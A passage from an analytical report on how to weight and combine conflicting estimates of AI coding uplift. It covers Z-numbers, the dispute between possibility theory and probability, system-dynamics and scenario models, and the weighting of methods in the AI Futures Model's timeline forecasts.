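Equal weighting already counts the copy as new evidence, and similarity weighting also raises both surveys' weights because they agree. The climate scientists' scheme instead makes copies share one weight, which would leave the experiment at 1/2. A modeller who knew about the copying could halve each survey's importance, but with β at 0.5 the experiment would still get only 31%.

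The similarity measure also penalises precision. A narrow estimate of (1.0, 1.1, 1.3) lies inside a vague one of (0.5, 1.1, 3) and has the same peak, but their similarity is only 0.12. Two vague surveys can easily score as more similar to each other than either does to a precise trial.

Hsu and Chen require the estimates to overlap, and would send experts whose estimates don't overlap back to talk or find new information. They reason that neither side would accept an average that falls between the two ranges. This is sensible advice for a committee, but more discussion can't change the result of a finished trial. Chen (1998) proposed another method that drops the requirement. If a modeller kept Hsu and Chen's method but ignored the requirement for the trial, expert and survey above, the only overlap would be the small one between the expert and the survey, from 2x to 2.2x. With β at 0, that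 overlap would give the expert and the survey half the weight each and the trial none.

### Z-numbers

In *The concept of a Z-number*, Zadeh (2011) proposed writing an estimate and its reliability as a pair (A, B), both of which can be fuzzy. In *A Decade of the Z-Numbers*, Banerjee, Pal and Pal (2022) give the example of a trip to work that takes "about an hour, generally". Greenblatt's low-confidence guess about uplift at Anthropic can be written as (about 1.55x, not very sure).

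Formally, B restricts the probability of A. If p is the unknown probability density of the quantity, then

probability of A = ∫ (membership of x in A) × p(x) dx

and this number has to fit B. For instance, if uplift is equally likely to be anywhere from 2x to 6x, "about 4x", written (2, 4, 6), has a probability of 0.5. Many other densities would give the same answer, and a full calculation has to carry all of them along. So most users first convert the pair into an ordinary fuzzy number.

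Kang and colleagues published the usual conversion in 2012. The analyst defuzzifies B into a single number α, then multiplies every point of A by √α. *Converting Z-number to Fuzzy Number using Fuzzy Expected Value* (Akhbari, 2017) applies this to the pair ((24, 30, 36), sure). "Sure" has a centroid of 0.922, whose square root is 0.96, so the peak moves from 30 to 28.8. Akhbari objects that the estimate has changed size for no reason.

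Coding uplift shows how serious this is. The same method, with the stated reliabilities as α, gives:

| Source | Reliability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 0.8 | (1.0, 1.1, 1.3) | (0.89, 0.98, 1.16) |
| Expert | 0.5 | (1.4, 1.7, 2.2) | (0.99, 1.20, 1.56) |
| Survey | 0.3 | (2, 4, 6) | (1.10, 2.19, 3.29) |

The trial found that AI sped programmers up by 10%. Because the modeller isn't completely sure of the trial, the conversion turns this into a 2% slowdown. If the modeller had recorded time per task instead of speed, the same doubt would have shortened the tasks and put the trial's peak at a speedup of 1.23x. The conversion also shrinks the survey's range by almost half, though doubt about a source should widen its range. The three sources hardly overlapped before the conversion and all overlap after it, so the conversion has created an agreement that wasn't in the evidence.

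The square root in Kang's method comes from a questionable step. The method lowers the triangle's height from 1 to α, then replaces it with a full-height triangle that has the same value of ∫ x × membership dx, which it gets by multiplying every x by √α. That integral would have to be divided by the triangle's area to give an average. The result of that division is the centroid, which doesn't move when the triangle gets lower, so no correction was needed.

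Akhbari's own conversion keeps the centre fixed and narrows the range as reliability rises. It turns ((24, 30, 36), sure) into a flat-topped fuzzy number from 28.8 to 31.2. This range is for the *expected value*, not the quantity itself, and it depends on assuming a uniform distribution.

Even a better conversion merges the range and its reliability, so a wide range from a source the modeller trusts and a narrow range from a doubtful one may look alike afterwards. Banerjee and colleagues note that others have developed methods to calculate with Z-numbers directly, but that these require much more computation. *Triangular Z-Numbers Using Centroid Method* (2026) still lists the lack of a conversion that preserves the information as an obstacle to practical use.

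Zadeh's definition is also a problem because, as *Z-numbers as Generalized Probability Boxes* points out, a Z-number whose attached probability is 1 doesn't reduce to the original fuzzy statement. The integral can equal 1 only if all the probability sits where the membership is 1, so "about 4x, with certainty" becomes "exactly 4x". The paper's remedy starts from plain ranges. It represents "between 2x and 6x, with a probability of at least 0.3" as a belief-function mass of 0.3 on that range and 0.7 on "don't know", which is the same as Shafer's discounting at a rate of 0.7. For a modeller who has only a range and a rough reliability, this is simpler than a Z-number and loses no information.

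### The dispute with probabilists

The practical argument for fuzzy numbers is that people can supply them. Sandri, Dubois and Kalfsbeek (1995), in *Elicitation, assessment, and pooling of expert judgments using possibility theory*, argue that a full probability distribution seems too detailed for an individual to provide. *An interactive method of fuzzy probability elicitation in risk analysis* suggests that experts may find it easier to answer "low" or "high", which the analyst can translate into fuzzy numbers. According to *Experimental comparison of probabilistic methods and fuzzy sets for designing under uncertainty*, a probabilistic model also needs assumptions that nobody can check when there is little data.

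Some of the evidence on coding uplift is verbal in this way. Anthropic wrote that the true figure was probably "somewhat lower" than 4x, which a modeller could represent as the fuzzy number (2, 3, 4). But Anthropic supplied none of those three numbers, and another modeller might read the same words as (3, 3.5, 4). Choosing between them matters as much as choosing a probability distribution would.

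Probabilists object more basically that a membership of 0.4, unlike a probability of 40%, has no meaning by itself in terms of bets or how often such events happen. It is therefore unclear what would show it to be wrong. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, challenged users of fuzzy logic and belief functions to name anything their methods could do that probability could not do better.

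Lindley had already given a formal argument in 1982. Suppose a forecaster assigns a number to each event and receives a penalty that depends on the number and on whether the event happens, and the penalties are added together. Lindley showed that unless the numbers are probabilities, or can be turned into probabilities by a fixed formula, some other set of numbers would give a lower total penalty whatever happens.

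The expert with the estimate (1.4, 1.7, 2.2) gave "more than 2x" a possibility of 0.4 and "2x or less" a possibility of 1. Take the squared difference from the truth as the penalty, and compare these numbers with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8:

| Outcome | Penalty for 0.4 and 1 | Penalty for 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2x | 0.36 + 1 = 1.36 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| 2x or less | 0.16 + 0 = 0.16 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |

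The probabilities win either way, so the expert could have known before learning anything more about uplift that the possibilities were a bad choice.

Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991) made two replies in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*. The first is that possibility measures are limits of other measures that pass Lindley's test. This doesn't help much, because the limit can fail the test even if every measure leading up to it passes, as in the table. The second is that the result depends on adding up the penalties. With some other ways of combining them, measures that no formula turns into probabilities can pass. This is correct, but adding up errors is natural for anyone who makes many forecasts and wants them to be accurate overall.

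*Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) extends Lindley's argument to several non-classical logics. In these logics every statement still has a truth value of 0 or 1, so the extension doesn't cover fuzzy logic, where truth comes in degrees.

Possibility theory has a better answer. Dubois and Prade read a possibility as an upper bound on probability rather than a best guess, and necessity as the lower bound. The expert's numbers then mean that the probability of more than 2x is between 0 and 40%, and the probability of 2x or less is between 60% and 100%. Under this reading, an α-cut contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, so a fuzzy number is a set of nested confidence intervals.

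A fuzzy number can be built from a study's intervals. The returning developers in METR's follow-up had a speedup of 1.22x, with a 95% interval from 0.92x to 1.61x. The standard error from the earlier calculations gives a 50% interval from 1.11x to 1.34x. Values inside the 50% interval get a possibility of 1, values between the two intervals get 0.5, and values outside both get 0.05. More intervals would make the steps smoother. Like METR's intervals, the fuzzy number does not account for bias.

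Triangles can be justified in a similar way. Dubois and Prade report that if a quantity lies between two limits and its distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the triangle on those limits gives valid upper bounds on probabilities whatever the distribution's exact shape, and no tighter fuzzy number does so. For the survey's (2, 4, 6), the chance of a value outside 3x to 5x is then at most 50%, and a uniform distribution reaches that bound exactly. A lopsided triangle like the expert's also gives valid bounds if the distribution has a single peak at the same value as the triangle's, here 1.7x. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) surveys other methods.

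Reading memberships as upper bounds on probability gives them a testable meaning. Of the many events to which a source assigns a possibility of 0.4, no more than 40% should happen. But a source that assigns everything a possibility of 1 can never fail this test, so the test must be combined with a reward for informativeness, as in Cooke's method. A fully satisfactory score may not exist. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler draw on a theorem that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that always makes reporting one's real bounds the single best strategy. A modeller who wants to set credibility weights from track records therefore loses the option of a strictly proper score by collecting possibilities instead of probabilities.

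The dispute is partly about accuracy, which researchers can test. Haftka, Rosca and Nikolaidis applied probabilistic and possibilistic methods to the results of a domino-tower competition. They used real data to expose the methods to modelling errors that artificial data leave out. *Forecast of environment systems using expert judgements* (Rohmer and Chojnacki, 2021) compares a possibilistic way of pooling experts' estimates with Cooke's Classical Model. Neither study shows which approach would forecast AI better. But Rohmer and Chojnacki's comparison would be easy to repeat with a panel of AI forecasters, since an analyst can turn the quantiles that Cooke's method already collects into fuzzy numbers.

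## Running system-dynamics and scenario models on disputed inputs

A model's equations can make the disagreement between rival estimates of coding uplift much larger or smaller in the forecasts. Because of these equations, averaging the estimates before running the model can also give a very different forecast from running the model on each estimate and averaging the results.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

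A system-dynamics model simulates quantities that accumulate over time. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) lists four building blocks. A stock is an accumulated quantity, such as a company's paying users. A flow adds to a stock or subtracts from it. A constant stays the same for the whole run, while the model recalculates an auxiliary at every step. Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flow.

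In a hypothetical model of an AI company, the stock is the capability of its AI, now at 100 points. The company's researchers would add 20 points a year without AI, so the flow into the stock is 20 points a year times the coding uplift. Uplift minus 1 doubles with every 30 points of capability, so better AI speeds up further improvement. Two modellers agree on all of this, but one puts today's uplift at 1.1x and the other at 1.5x.

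| Uplift today | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 100 | 122 | 145 | 171 |
| 1.5x | 100 | 130 | 170 | 240 |
| Gap | 0 | 8 | 25 | 69 |

If uplift stayed at its starting value, the gap after three years would be 24 points. Feedback nearly triples that gap, because the company with the higher uplift gets better AI sooner, which raises its uplift again. The disagreement about dates grows much less. The slower company reaches 240 points about two years after the faster one, compared with 1.7 years if uplift stayed constant.

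Bottlenecks narrow the gap. If the flow uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour speed, which allows for limited computing power, the gap after three years is only 22 points. A modeller who leaves out the bottleneck will therefore exaggerate how much the dispute over uplift matters.

Feedback of this kind seems to have started. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November METR report that concluded AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi warns that small changes in acceleration can greatly shift when events happen.

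### A three-parameter extrapolation

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a forecast of the Automated Coder that anyone can work out by hand. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, and needs only the present uplift, its doubling time and the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

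The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1x means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The count starts in August 2026, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Months to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
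| 1.04x | METR's new recruits | 8.9 | 44 |
| 1.07x | METR's two groups combined | 8.1 | 40 |
| 1.22x | METR's returning developers | 6.4 | 32 |
| 1.75x | Trial and poll after the invented bias corrections | 4.7 | 23 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff poll | 2.7 | 13 |

Small differences near 1x have a large effect. Moving from 1.04x to 1.07x shortens the wait by four months, as much as moving from 4x to 6.25x. But METR's trials can't distinguish 1.04x from 1.07x, and the withheld tasks probably biased both figures downward.

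The estimates also have different dates. If uplift was 1.07x in late 2025, about ten months before the forecast, the formula implies it had grown to 1.28x by August 2026. Anthropic's 4x from March would have become 7x. The two waits from August are therefore about 30 and 8 months, rather than 40 and 13. For simplicity, the remaining examples treat all estimates as current unless they give a date.

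The other two inputs matter less in this case. Lifland and colleagues note that the figure in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, doubling about every two months. They lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait starting from 2x would fall to 15 months. Raising the target to 32x, the median in the full AI Futures Model, would add 3.5 months to Kokotajlo's 21.

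Revised inputs have moved the AI Futures Project's published forecasts by similar amounts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because an assumed doubling time fell from 5.5 to 4 months.

### Run each estimate before averaging

Suppose a modeller gives estimates of 1.07x and 4x equal weight. Averaging them first gives 2.54x, which the formula converts to a wait of 18 months. Running the formula on each estimate first gives waits of 40 and 13 months, which average 27. The order of the steps changes the forecast by nine months, even with the same inputs and weights.

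The difference arises because the wait depends on the logarithm of (uplift − 1). Raising an already high uplift saves little time, so averaging the uplifts lets the 4x estimate cancel too much of the delay that 1.07x implies. In this formula, averaging different uplifts always gives an earlier date than averaging the waits. Unequal weights don't remove the problem. With a weight of 0.8 on 1.07x and 0.2 on 4x, averaging the uplifts gives 24 months, while averaging the waits gives 35.

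Averaging before or after running the model gives the same result if the input is expressed as uplift minus 1 and the average is a geometric mean. With values of 0.07 and 3, the wait is 27 months either way. This works only because the model is so simple. A model with feedback, limits and several uncertain inputs rarely has a scale on which the order makes no difference, and a modeller would have to find a new one for each output.

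Sampling the rival estimates as a mixture is safer. For each run, the computer picks a source with a probability equal to its credibility weight, draws a value from that source's distribution, and keeps that value for the whole run. This is equivalent to using the linear pool as the input. If the two estimates have equal weight, half the runs reach the Automated Coder at 13 months and half at 40. Neither source supports the average of 27 months, so the modeller should show the two groups of runs separately.

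It is essential to keep the same source for the whole run. If a simulation picked a new source every month, high and low values would largely cancel over a long run, and nearly all the runs would end up close together. Picking anew each month would be right for something that fluctuates monthly, such as sales, but a dispute about what uplift is today doesn't average out over time.

Mixture sampling is no substitute for correcting known biases. The invented corrections used earlier gave estimates of 1.6x and 2.0x, which produce waits of 25 and 21 months and remove most of the disagreement. The combined estimate of 1.75x (1.1x to 2.8x) gives a wait of 23 months (17 to 38). The low end of the input interval lengthens the wait by 15 months, while the high end shortens it by only six.

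Sampling whole distributions causes another problem near 1x. METR's combined estimate had an interval from 0.95x to 1.20x, so about one draw in eight falls below 1x. The formula has no answer for those draws, because uplift minus 1 is negative and stays negative however often it doubles. Deleting those runs would remove the most sceptical part of the evidence. Setting a minimum uplift of 1.01x gives those runs a wait of 54 months, and 1.001x gives them 71, so the mean wait depends on an arbitrary choice. The modeller can avoid this by counting such runs as "not reached" and reporting the median, or the share of runs that reach the milestone by each date.

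### Carrying fuzzy numbers through the equations

*Fuzzy system dynamics* (Tessem and Davidsen, 1994) proposed fuzzy numbers as an alternative to probabilities in system-dynamics models. The modeller expresses the vague inputs as fuzzy numbers and runs the equations on their alpha-cuts, which are the ranges of values with at least a given degree of membership. Some versions of the method replace an equation with a verbal rule, such as "if adoption is high, growth is slow".

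As a simple example, the three-parameter formula can take the triangular fuzzy number (1.07, 2, 4) as the present uplift and (3.5, 5, 6.5) months as the doubling time, with the target fixed at 20x. The peaks give a wait of 21 months. At a membership of 0.5, uplift runs from 1.54x to 3x and the doubling time from 4.25 to 5.75 months. Combining the highest uplift with the shortest doubling time gives the shortest wait, 14 months, and the opposite pair gives the longest, 30 months. The full triangles give a range of 9 to 53 months.

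Monte Carlo sampling, which draws random values for every run, usually gives a narrower range of results than fuzzy arithmetic. If two inputs are independent and each has a 10% chance of falling in the slowest part of its range, both do so in only 1% of runs. In fuzzy arithmetic, a combination of two slow values takes the lower of their two membership grades, and needing both values does not reduce it further. Schjær-Jacobsen (2010), in *Numerical Calculation of Economic Uncertainty by Intervals and Fuzzy Numbers*, found substantially more uncertainty with fuzzy numbers than with Monte Carlo on the same input data.

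The wider range can be useful because it allows for every combination of inputs, so it holds however the inputs depend on each other, whereas an ordinary Monte Carlo run assumes they are independent. But fuzzy arithmetic can also produce wrong ranges. Suppose an AI company has 100 subscribers and loses a constant but unknown share of them each month, between 10% and 30%. The model calculates each month's stock of subscribers as the old stock minus the rate times the old stock.

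| Month | Range from interval arithmetic | Correct range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 to 90 | 70 to 90 |
| 2 | 43 to 83 | 49 to 81 |
| 3 | 18 to 79 | 34 to 73 |
| 4 | −6 to 77 | 24 to 66 |

By the fourth month, the calculated range for the number of subscribers includes negative values. The old stock appears twice in the equation, and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated. For the low end, it subtracts 30% of the *highest* possible stock from the *lowest* possible stock. Each month's calculation starts from the previous month's overly wide range. Writing the equation as the old stock times (1 − rate) would remove the error here, but the feedback loops in a large model rarely allow such a simple fix.

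Măceş and Stadtherr (2012), in *Computing Fuzzy Trajectories for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, call this the dependency problem and describe a second one, the wrapping effect. Suppose high AI capability always goes with high computing power. The possible pairs of values then form a narrow diagonal band, but a method that stores a separate range for each stock draws a rectangle around it. The rectangle includes high capability with little computing power, which can't happen, and the next step starts from the whole rectangle. The National Academies' *Uncertainty in Stock Assessment Methods and Models* warns that ranges can grow rapidly in some applications and lead to overly conservative advice on managing fisheries.

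The usual remedy is global optimisation. For each alpha-cut, a computer searches for the fixed input values that give the lowest and highest results of the whole run. *Fuzzy System Dynamics* (Tessem and Davidsen, 1993), an earlier version of their paper, already said that interacting variables made this necessary. The search can take a lot of computation, so many analysts run the model only at selected points of each cut, which can make the range too narrow.

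An example from Schjær-Jacobsen shows both errors. A company sets a price between 55 and 65, and the quantity it sells falls as the price rises. Its profit is 15,750 at either end and peaks at 16,000 in between. Interval arithmetic gives a profit range of 3,750 to 27,750, which is far too wide. Testing only the two end prices gives 15,750 both times, so the profit wrongly appears certain.

Măceş and Stadtherr avoid sampling by writing each stock as a polynomial in the uncertain inputs, plus a small range for the remaining error. The polynomial records where the same input appears more than once. *Fuzzy Causal Loop Diagrams* (Dortmans, Bocsárdi and Kaymak, 2026) uses fuzzy methods to estimate how important each causal link in a diagram is, which helps more with building a model than with running it on disputed numbers.

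For coding uplift, Monte Carlo with a mixture seems the better default. It preserves the credibility weights, and modellers can apply it to an existing model without rewriting the equations. A fuzzy calculation with proper optimisation is a useful second check when the modeller does not know how the inputs depend on one another.

### Inputs that depend on each other

Most Monte Carlo runs draw each input independently. Zhao (2026), in *Modelling Parameter Interdependence in System Dynamics*, tested whether this matters in an epidemic model. Zhao used copulas, functions that link separate distributions into a joint one, to make the inputs depend on each other in different ways. Both the strength and the form of the dependence changed the uncertainty in the results. Zhao then estimated the dependence from COVID-19 data for many countries with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities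 influence the probabilities of others. The resulting ranges also differed from those produced by independent sampling.

The three-parameter formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose uplift is equally likely to be 1.07x or 4x, and the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5 or 6.5 months.

| Dependence between the inputs | Possible waits, in months | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 17, 28 or 53 | 27 |
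| High uplift goes with fast growth | 9 or 53 | 31 |
| High uplift goes with slow growth | 17 or 28 | 23 |

The middle row looks right for someone choosing between the trials and the surveys, because the high uplift and the fast growth both come from the surveys. If the survey respondents are accurate, both inputs favour an early date. The modeller should therefore draw a source first, then use all the numbers it supplies.

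However, the direction of the dependence is less obvious once the modeller corrects the surveys. If staff always exaggerated uplift *minus 1* by the same factor, the correction would lower the present uplift and leave the doubling time alone. Suppose instead that they exaggerated uplift itself by a factor of 1.2 in both surveys. The corrected figures are 1.04x and 3.33x, and uplift minus 1 has grown 56-fold in seven months instead of twelvefold. The doubling time falls from two months to 1.2, so lower uplift now goes with faster growth, and the forecast date becomes earlier, under four months away instead of five. Neither date is credible, but the example shows that a modeller can't correct one input and leave the others as they were.

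Zhao notes that system-dynamics experts recommend extending a model to include whatever makes its inputs depend on each other. Here that is how much people exaggerate, so the modeller could make exaggeration a separate input and use it to calculate both the present uplift and the uplift's doubling time.

### Fitting the model to observations

Once a model has predicted something observable, the modeller can compare the runs with what happened. The simplest method keeps the runs that match and discards the rest. Another keeps every run but adjusts its weight in proportion to how probable the observation was under it, as with the linear pool's weights earlier. If the poll starts with a weight of 0.2 and the observation is ten times as probable under the poll's estimate as under the trial's, the poll's weight rises to 0.71, so a few such observations can outweigh almost any initial credibility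 weights.

METR guessed in its November 2026 report that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by 1.7x. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the project's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

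They kept only the runs of the full model that matched 1.7x. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. Requiring the runs to also match a speedup of 1.2x in May made the forecast slower, because such runs usually had slower growth.

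The same evidence can roughly test the estimates of coding uplift. By Greenblatt's formulas, a 1.7x speedup of overall progress requires research labour to be about 3.7 times as fast. The calculation below treats the 3.7x figure as a coding uplift and projects each estimate to November with a doubling time of 5 months.

| Estimate | Date | Implied uplift in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, 1.07x | late 2025 | about 1.4x |
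| Bias-corrected, 1.75x | March 2026 | about 3.3x |
| Anthropic's poll, 4x | March 2026 | about 10x |

The bias-corrected estimate fits best. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3x to 3x, which corresponds to a labour speedup of about 1.7x to 8x, and the two uncorrected estimates fall outside even that range. But with a doubling time of 3.5 months, the trial's estimate would grow to about 1.75x and just fit. The observation therefore counts against certain *combinations* of uplift and growth, so inputs that were independent before the comparison become dependent after it. The test also relies on formulas that Greenblatt offered only as rough guides, and coding is just part of research labour.

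Treating 1.7x as exact gives METR's report far more influence than its wide range justifies. Outsiders also can't check the report properly. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. A modeller who calibrates to this figure still has to judge credibility, but only that of a single observation.

Other observations could move the model the other way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. The length of task that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, predicted. This doesn't directly contradict METR, since task length and the pace of research are different quantities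 and the companies differ. But a modeller who calibrated only to Naam's data would get a slower forecast, so it would be better to fit both sets of observations, with an error range for each.

When fewer than 4% of runs match an observation, the equations themselves may be wrong. Filtering would then select runs whose inputs happen to offset the error, without correcting the equations, and those runs may predict the following year poorly. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the inputs and the structure of their model but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

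### Leaving the estimates unweighted

Some analysts prefer to run the model on each rival estimate and present the results as separate scenarios, rather than weight the estimates. This is appealing when nobody can defend the weights, and many decisions can be made without a probability.

Sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how much the results change, is the usual first step. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) applies it to a simulation in which AI gradually takes over work. One input is the share of labour displacement that leads to unemployment instead of lower pay. Wossnig set it at 0.3, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, and called it the least-anchored input in the model. Varying it across that range, with the other inputs held at their central values, changes the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points.

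A single unemployment forecast from this model would mean very little, however the conflicting estimates were weighted. Other results are more robust. For example, Wossnig's ranking of the taxes that reach AI companies' profits from abroad barely depends on how large those profits are, so a government could use it without settling the dispute about unemployment.

Varying one input at a time can miss outcomes that depend on a combination of inputs, though. In Wossnig's model, unemployment rises towards half the workforce only if both a large share of displaced labour ends up out of work and automation creates no new tasks for people. With a moderate share and more new tasks, it settles between 10% and 20%.

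Robust decision making looks for actions that work acceptably in many scenarios, rather than the action that is best in the most likely one. In an invented example, a regulator can prepare for the Automated Coder with a crash programme or a slow one. The crash programme costs 40 and is ready within a year. The slow one costs 10, but causes a further loss of 100 if the Automated Coder arrives before it is ready.

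| | Arrival in 13 months | Arrival in 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 40 | 40 |
| Slow programme | 110 | 10 |

The crash programme has the lower expected cost if the chance of early arrival is above 30%, so the regulator only needs to judge whether the weight for the 4x estimate is above or below 0.3. The three ways of turning pedigree grades into weights gave Anthropic's poll weights of 0.2, 0.43 and 0.5, so the choice between them changes the decision. It wouldn't if the threshold were 10%, because all three weights are above that.

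A regulator who refuses to use any probability could choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret in a scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best action in that scenario. The largest regret is 30 for the crash programme and 70 for the slow one, so the regulator would choose the crash programme.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give similar advice on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for AI in the same way. They also recommend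 setting triggers for changing course, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They still see some value in prediction, and consider trends in computing power and investment informative.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried an unweighted approach to emergency planning in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. For each of four kinds of threat, they chose three yes/no features, such as whether the harm was intended, and collected a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They then rated which government capabilities would help in each scenario. Coordination between institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, so a government might be able to start on those before agreeing on its attitude to risk. This was only a pilot, which covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two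 people rated each.

The main objection is that a method without weights still relies on someone's judgement about which scenarios to include. In the regulator's case, minimising the largest regret selects the crash programme whether early arrival has a 40% chance or a 1% chance. At 1%, the slow programme would cost 11 on average, against 40 for the crash programme. If the regulator drops the early scenario, the slow programme wins, so the choice depends on whether somebody considered a 4x uplift plausible enough to include.

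Rules that count scenarios have a different weakness, which is that they give every scenario equal weight. If a planner ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help, five versions of one threat count five times. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

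Their own remedy is to cover every combination of features chosen in advance, which makes the selection of scenarios easier to criticise. They still had to choose the features, and when several scenarios fitted the same combination, they favoured the more severe one. They acknowledge that most of their scenarios suit a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

Modellers have to choose a range, just as they have to choose which scenarios to list. If Wossnig had varied the share of displaced labour that becomes unemployment from 0.2 to 0.4 instead of from 0.1 to 0.5, the swing in unemployment would have been roughly half as large, assuming a fairly linear response. Both ranges centre on 0.3, and running the model can't show which is right.

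## How current AI forecasting models weight their inputs

People who build AI forecasting models mostly read the conflicting evidence and choose a number or range by judgement. None of the models discussed below uses fuzzy numbers or belief functions, and explicit credibility weights are rare. The AI Futures Model has explicit weights, but they apply to three forecasting methods, not to the studies and surveys behind those methods.

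### Three methods in the AI Futures Model

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model used METR's time horizon to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate. The modellers guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, then used the trend in time horizons to work out how much effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) it would need.

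Lifland and colleagues came to see two large weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Suppose the horizon has to double 15 times and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes as long as the first, all 15 take 60 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 32 months, and even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40.

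The August version therefore added two methods, based on coding uplift and company revenue. All three methods run inside the same simulation, where one module calculates how much coding people and AI do together at each level of AI capability. The module needs three settings: today's uplift, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the capability at which the Automated Coder arrives. The time-horizon and revenue methods each set the arrival capability from their own trend. The uplift method instead specifies how fast uplift minus 1 is doubling today, and the simulation calculates the arrival capability from that.

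The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's revenue grows exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The forecasters then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by 15 points a year, but they expected growth to slow and chose medians of five- to sevenfold a year. A hundredfold increase takes two years at the observed rate and 2.4 to 2.9 years at the medians they chose. The choice of company also matters, because the same increase would take 3.3 to 4.2 years at OpenAI's three- to fourfold annual growth.

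The team had left revenue out of the December 2025 model because, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explained, revenue trends change constantly and no particular level of revenue clearly counts as artificial general intelligence. The paper still gave a rough extrapolation, in which revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year reaches $100 trillion at the end of 2031. At sevenfold growth, the same increase would take 4.4 years instead of six. Revenue growth in the eight months between the two versions thus supported the team's objection that revenue trends change.

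The model combines the three methods in a linear pool, or weighted mixture, and each author chose their own weights. A reader who copied the details of Kokotajlo's forecast from the AI Futures Project's website reported a weight of 49.9% for uplift, which leaves 50.1% for time horizon and revenue together. Kokotajlo's uplift method gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by November 2026, a 50% chance by October 2027 and a 90% chance by May 2031. The median is seven months earlier than the simple three-parameter extrapolation's median of May 2028, partly because uplift doubles faster in the full model as the Automated Coder approaches.

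### Why uplift gets the most weight

Lifland and colleagues trusted uplift most for two reasons. They found it easier to estimate the uplift an Automated Coder would provide than the time horizon or revenue that would correspond to one. They also expected uplift minus 1 to stay closer to an exponential trend than time horizon would. They acknowledged that time horizon is easier to measure, and that it measures coding ability more directly than revenue does.

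These are reasons to prefer a forecasting method, not reasons to trust its data. The uplift method has perhaps the most convenient equation of the three and the worst measurements. A modeller could reasonably give it half the weight because of its equation, then greatly widen the ranges of its inputs because of the poor measurements. The mixture allows this because it carries each method's uncertainty into the result, but it depends on the author choosing honest ranges.

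The first reason is also weaker than it looks. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that a speedup of any size doesn't show that AI could work without human programmers. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the other 5%, programmers would be 20 times as productive, but a company that laid them all off couldn't finish anything. Another commenter replied that the transition is continuous, so the speedup is still a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing everything.

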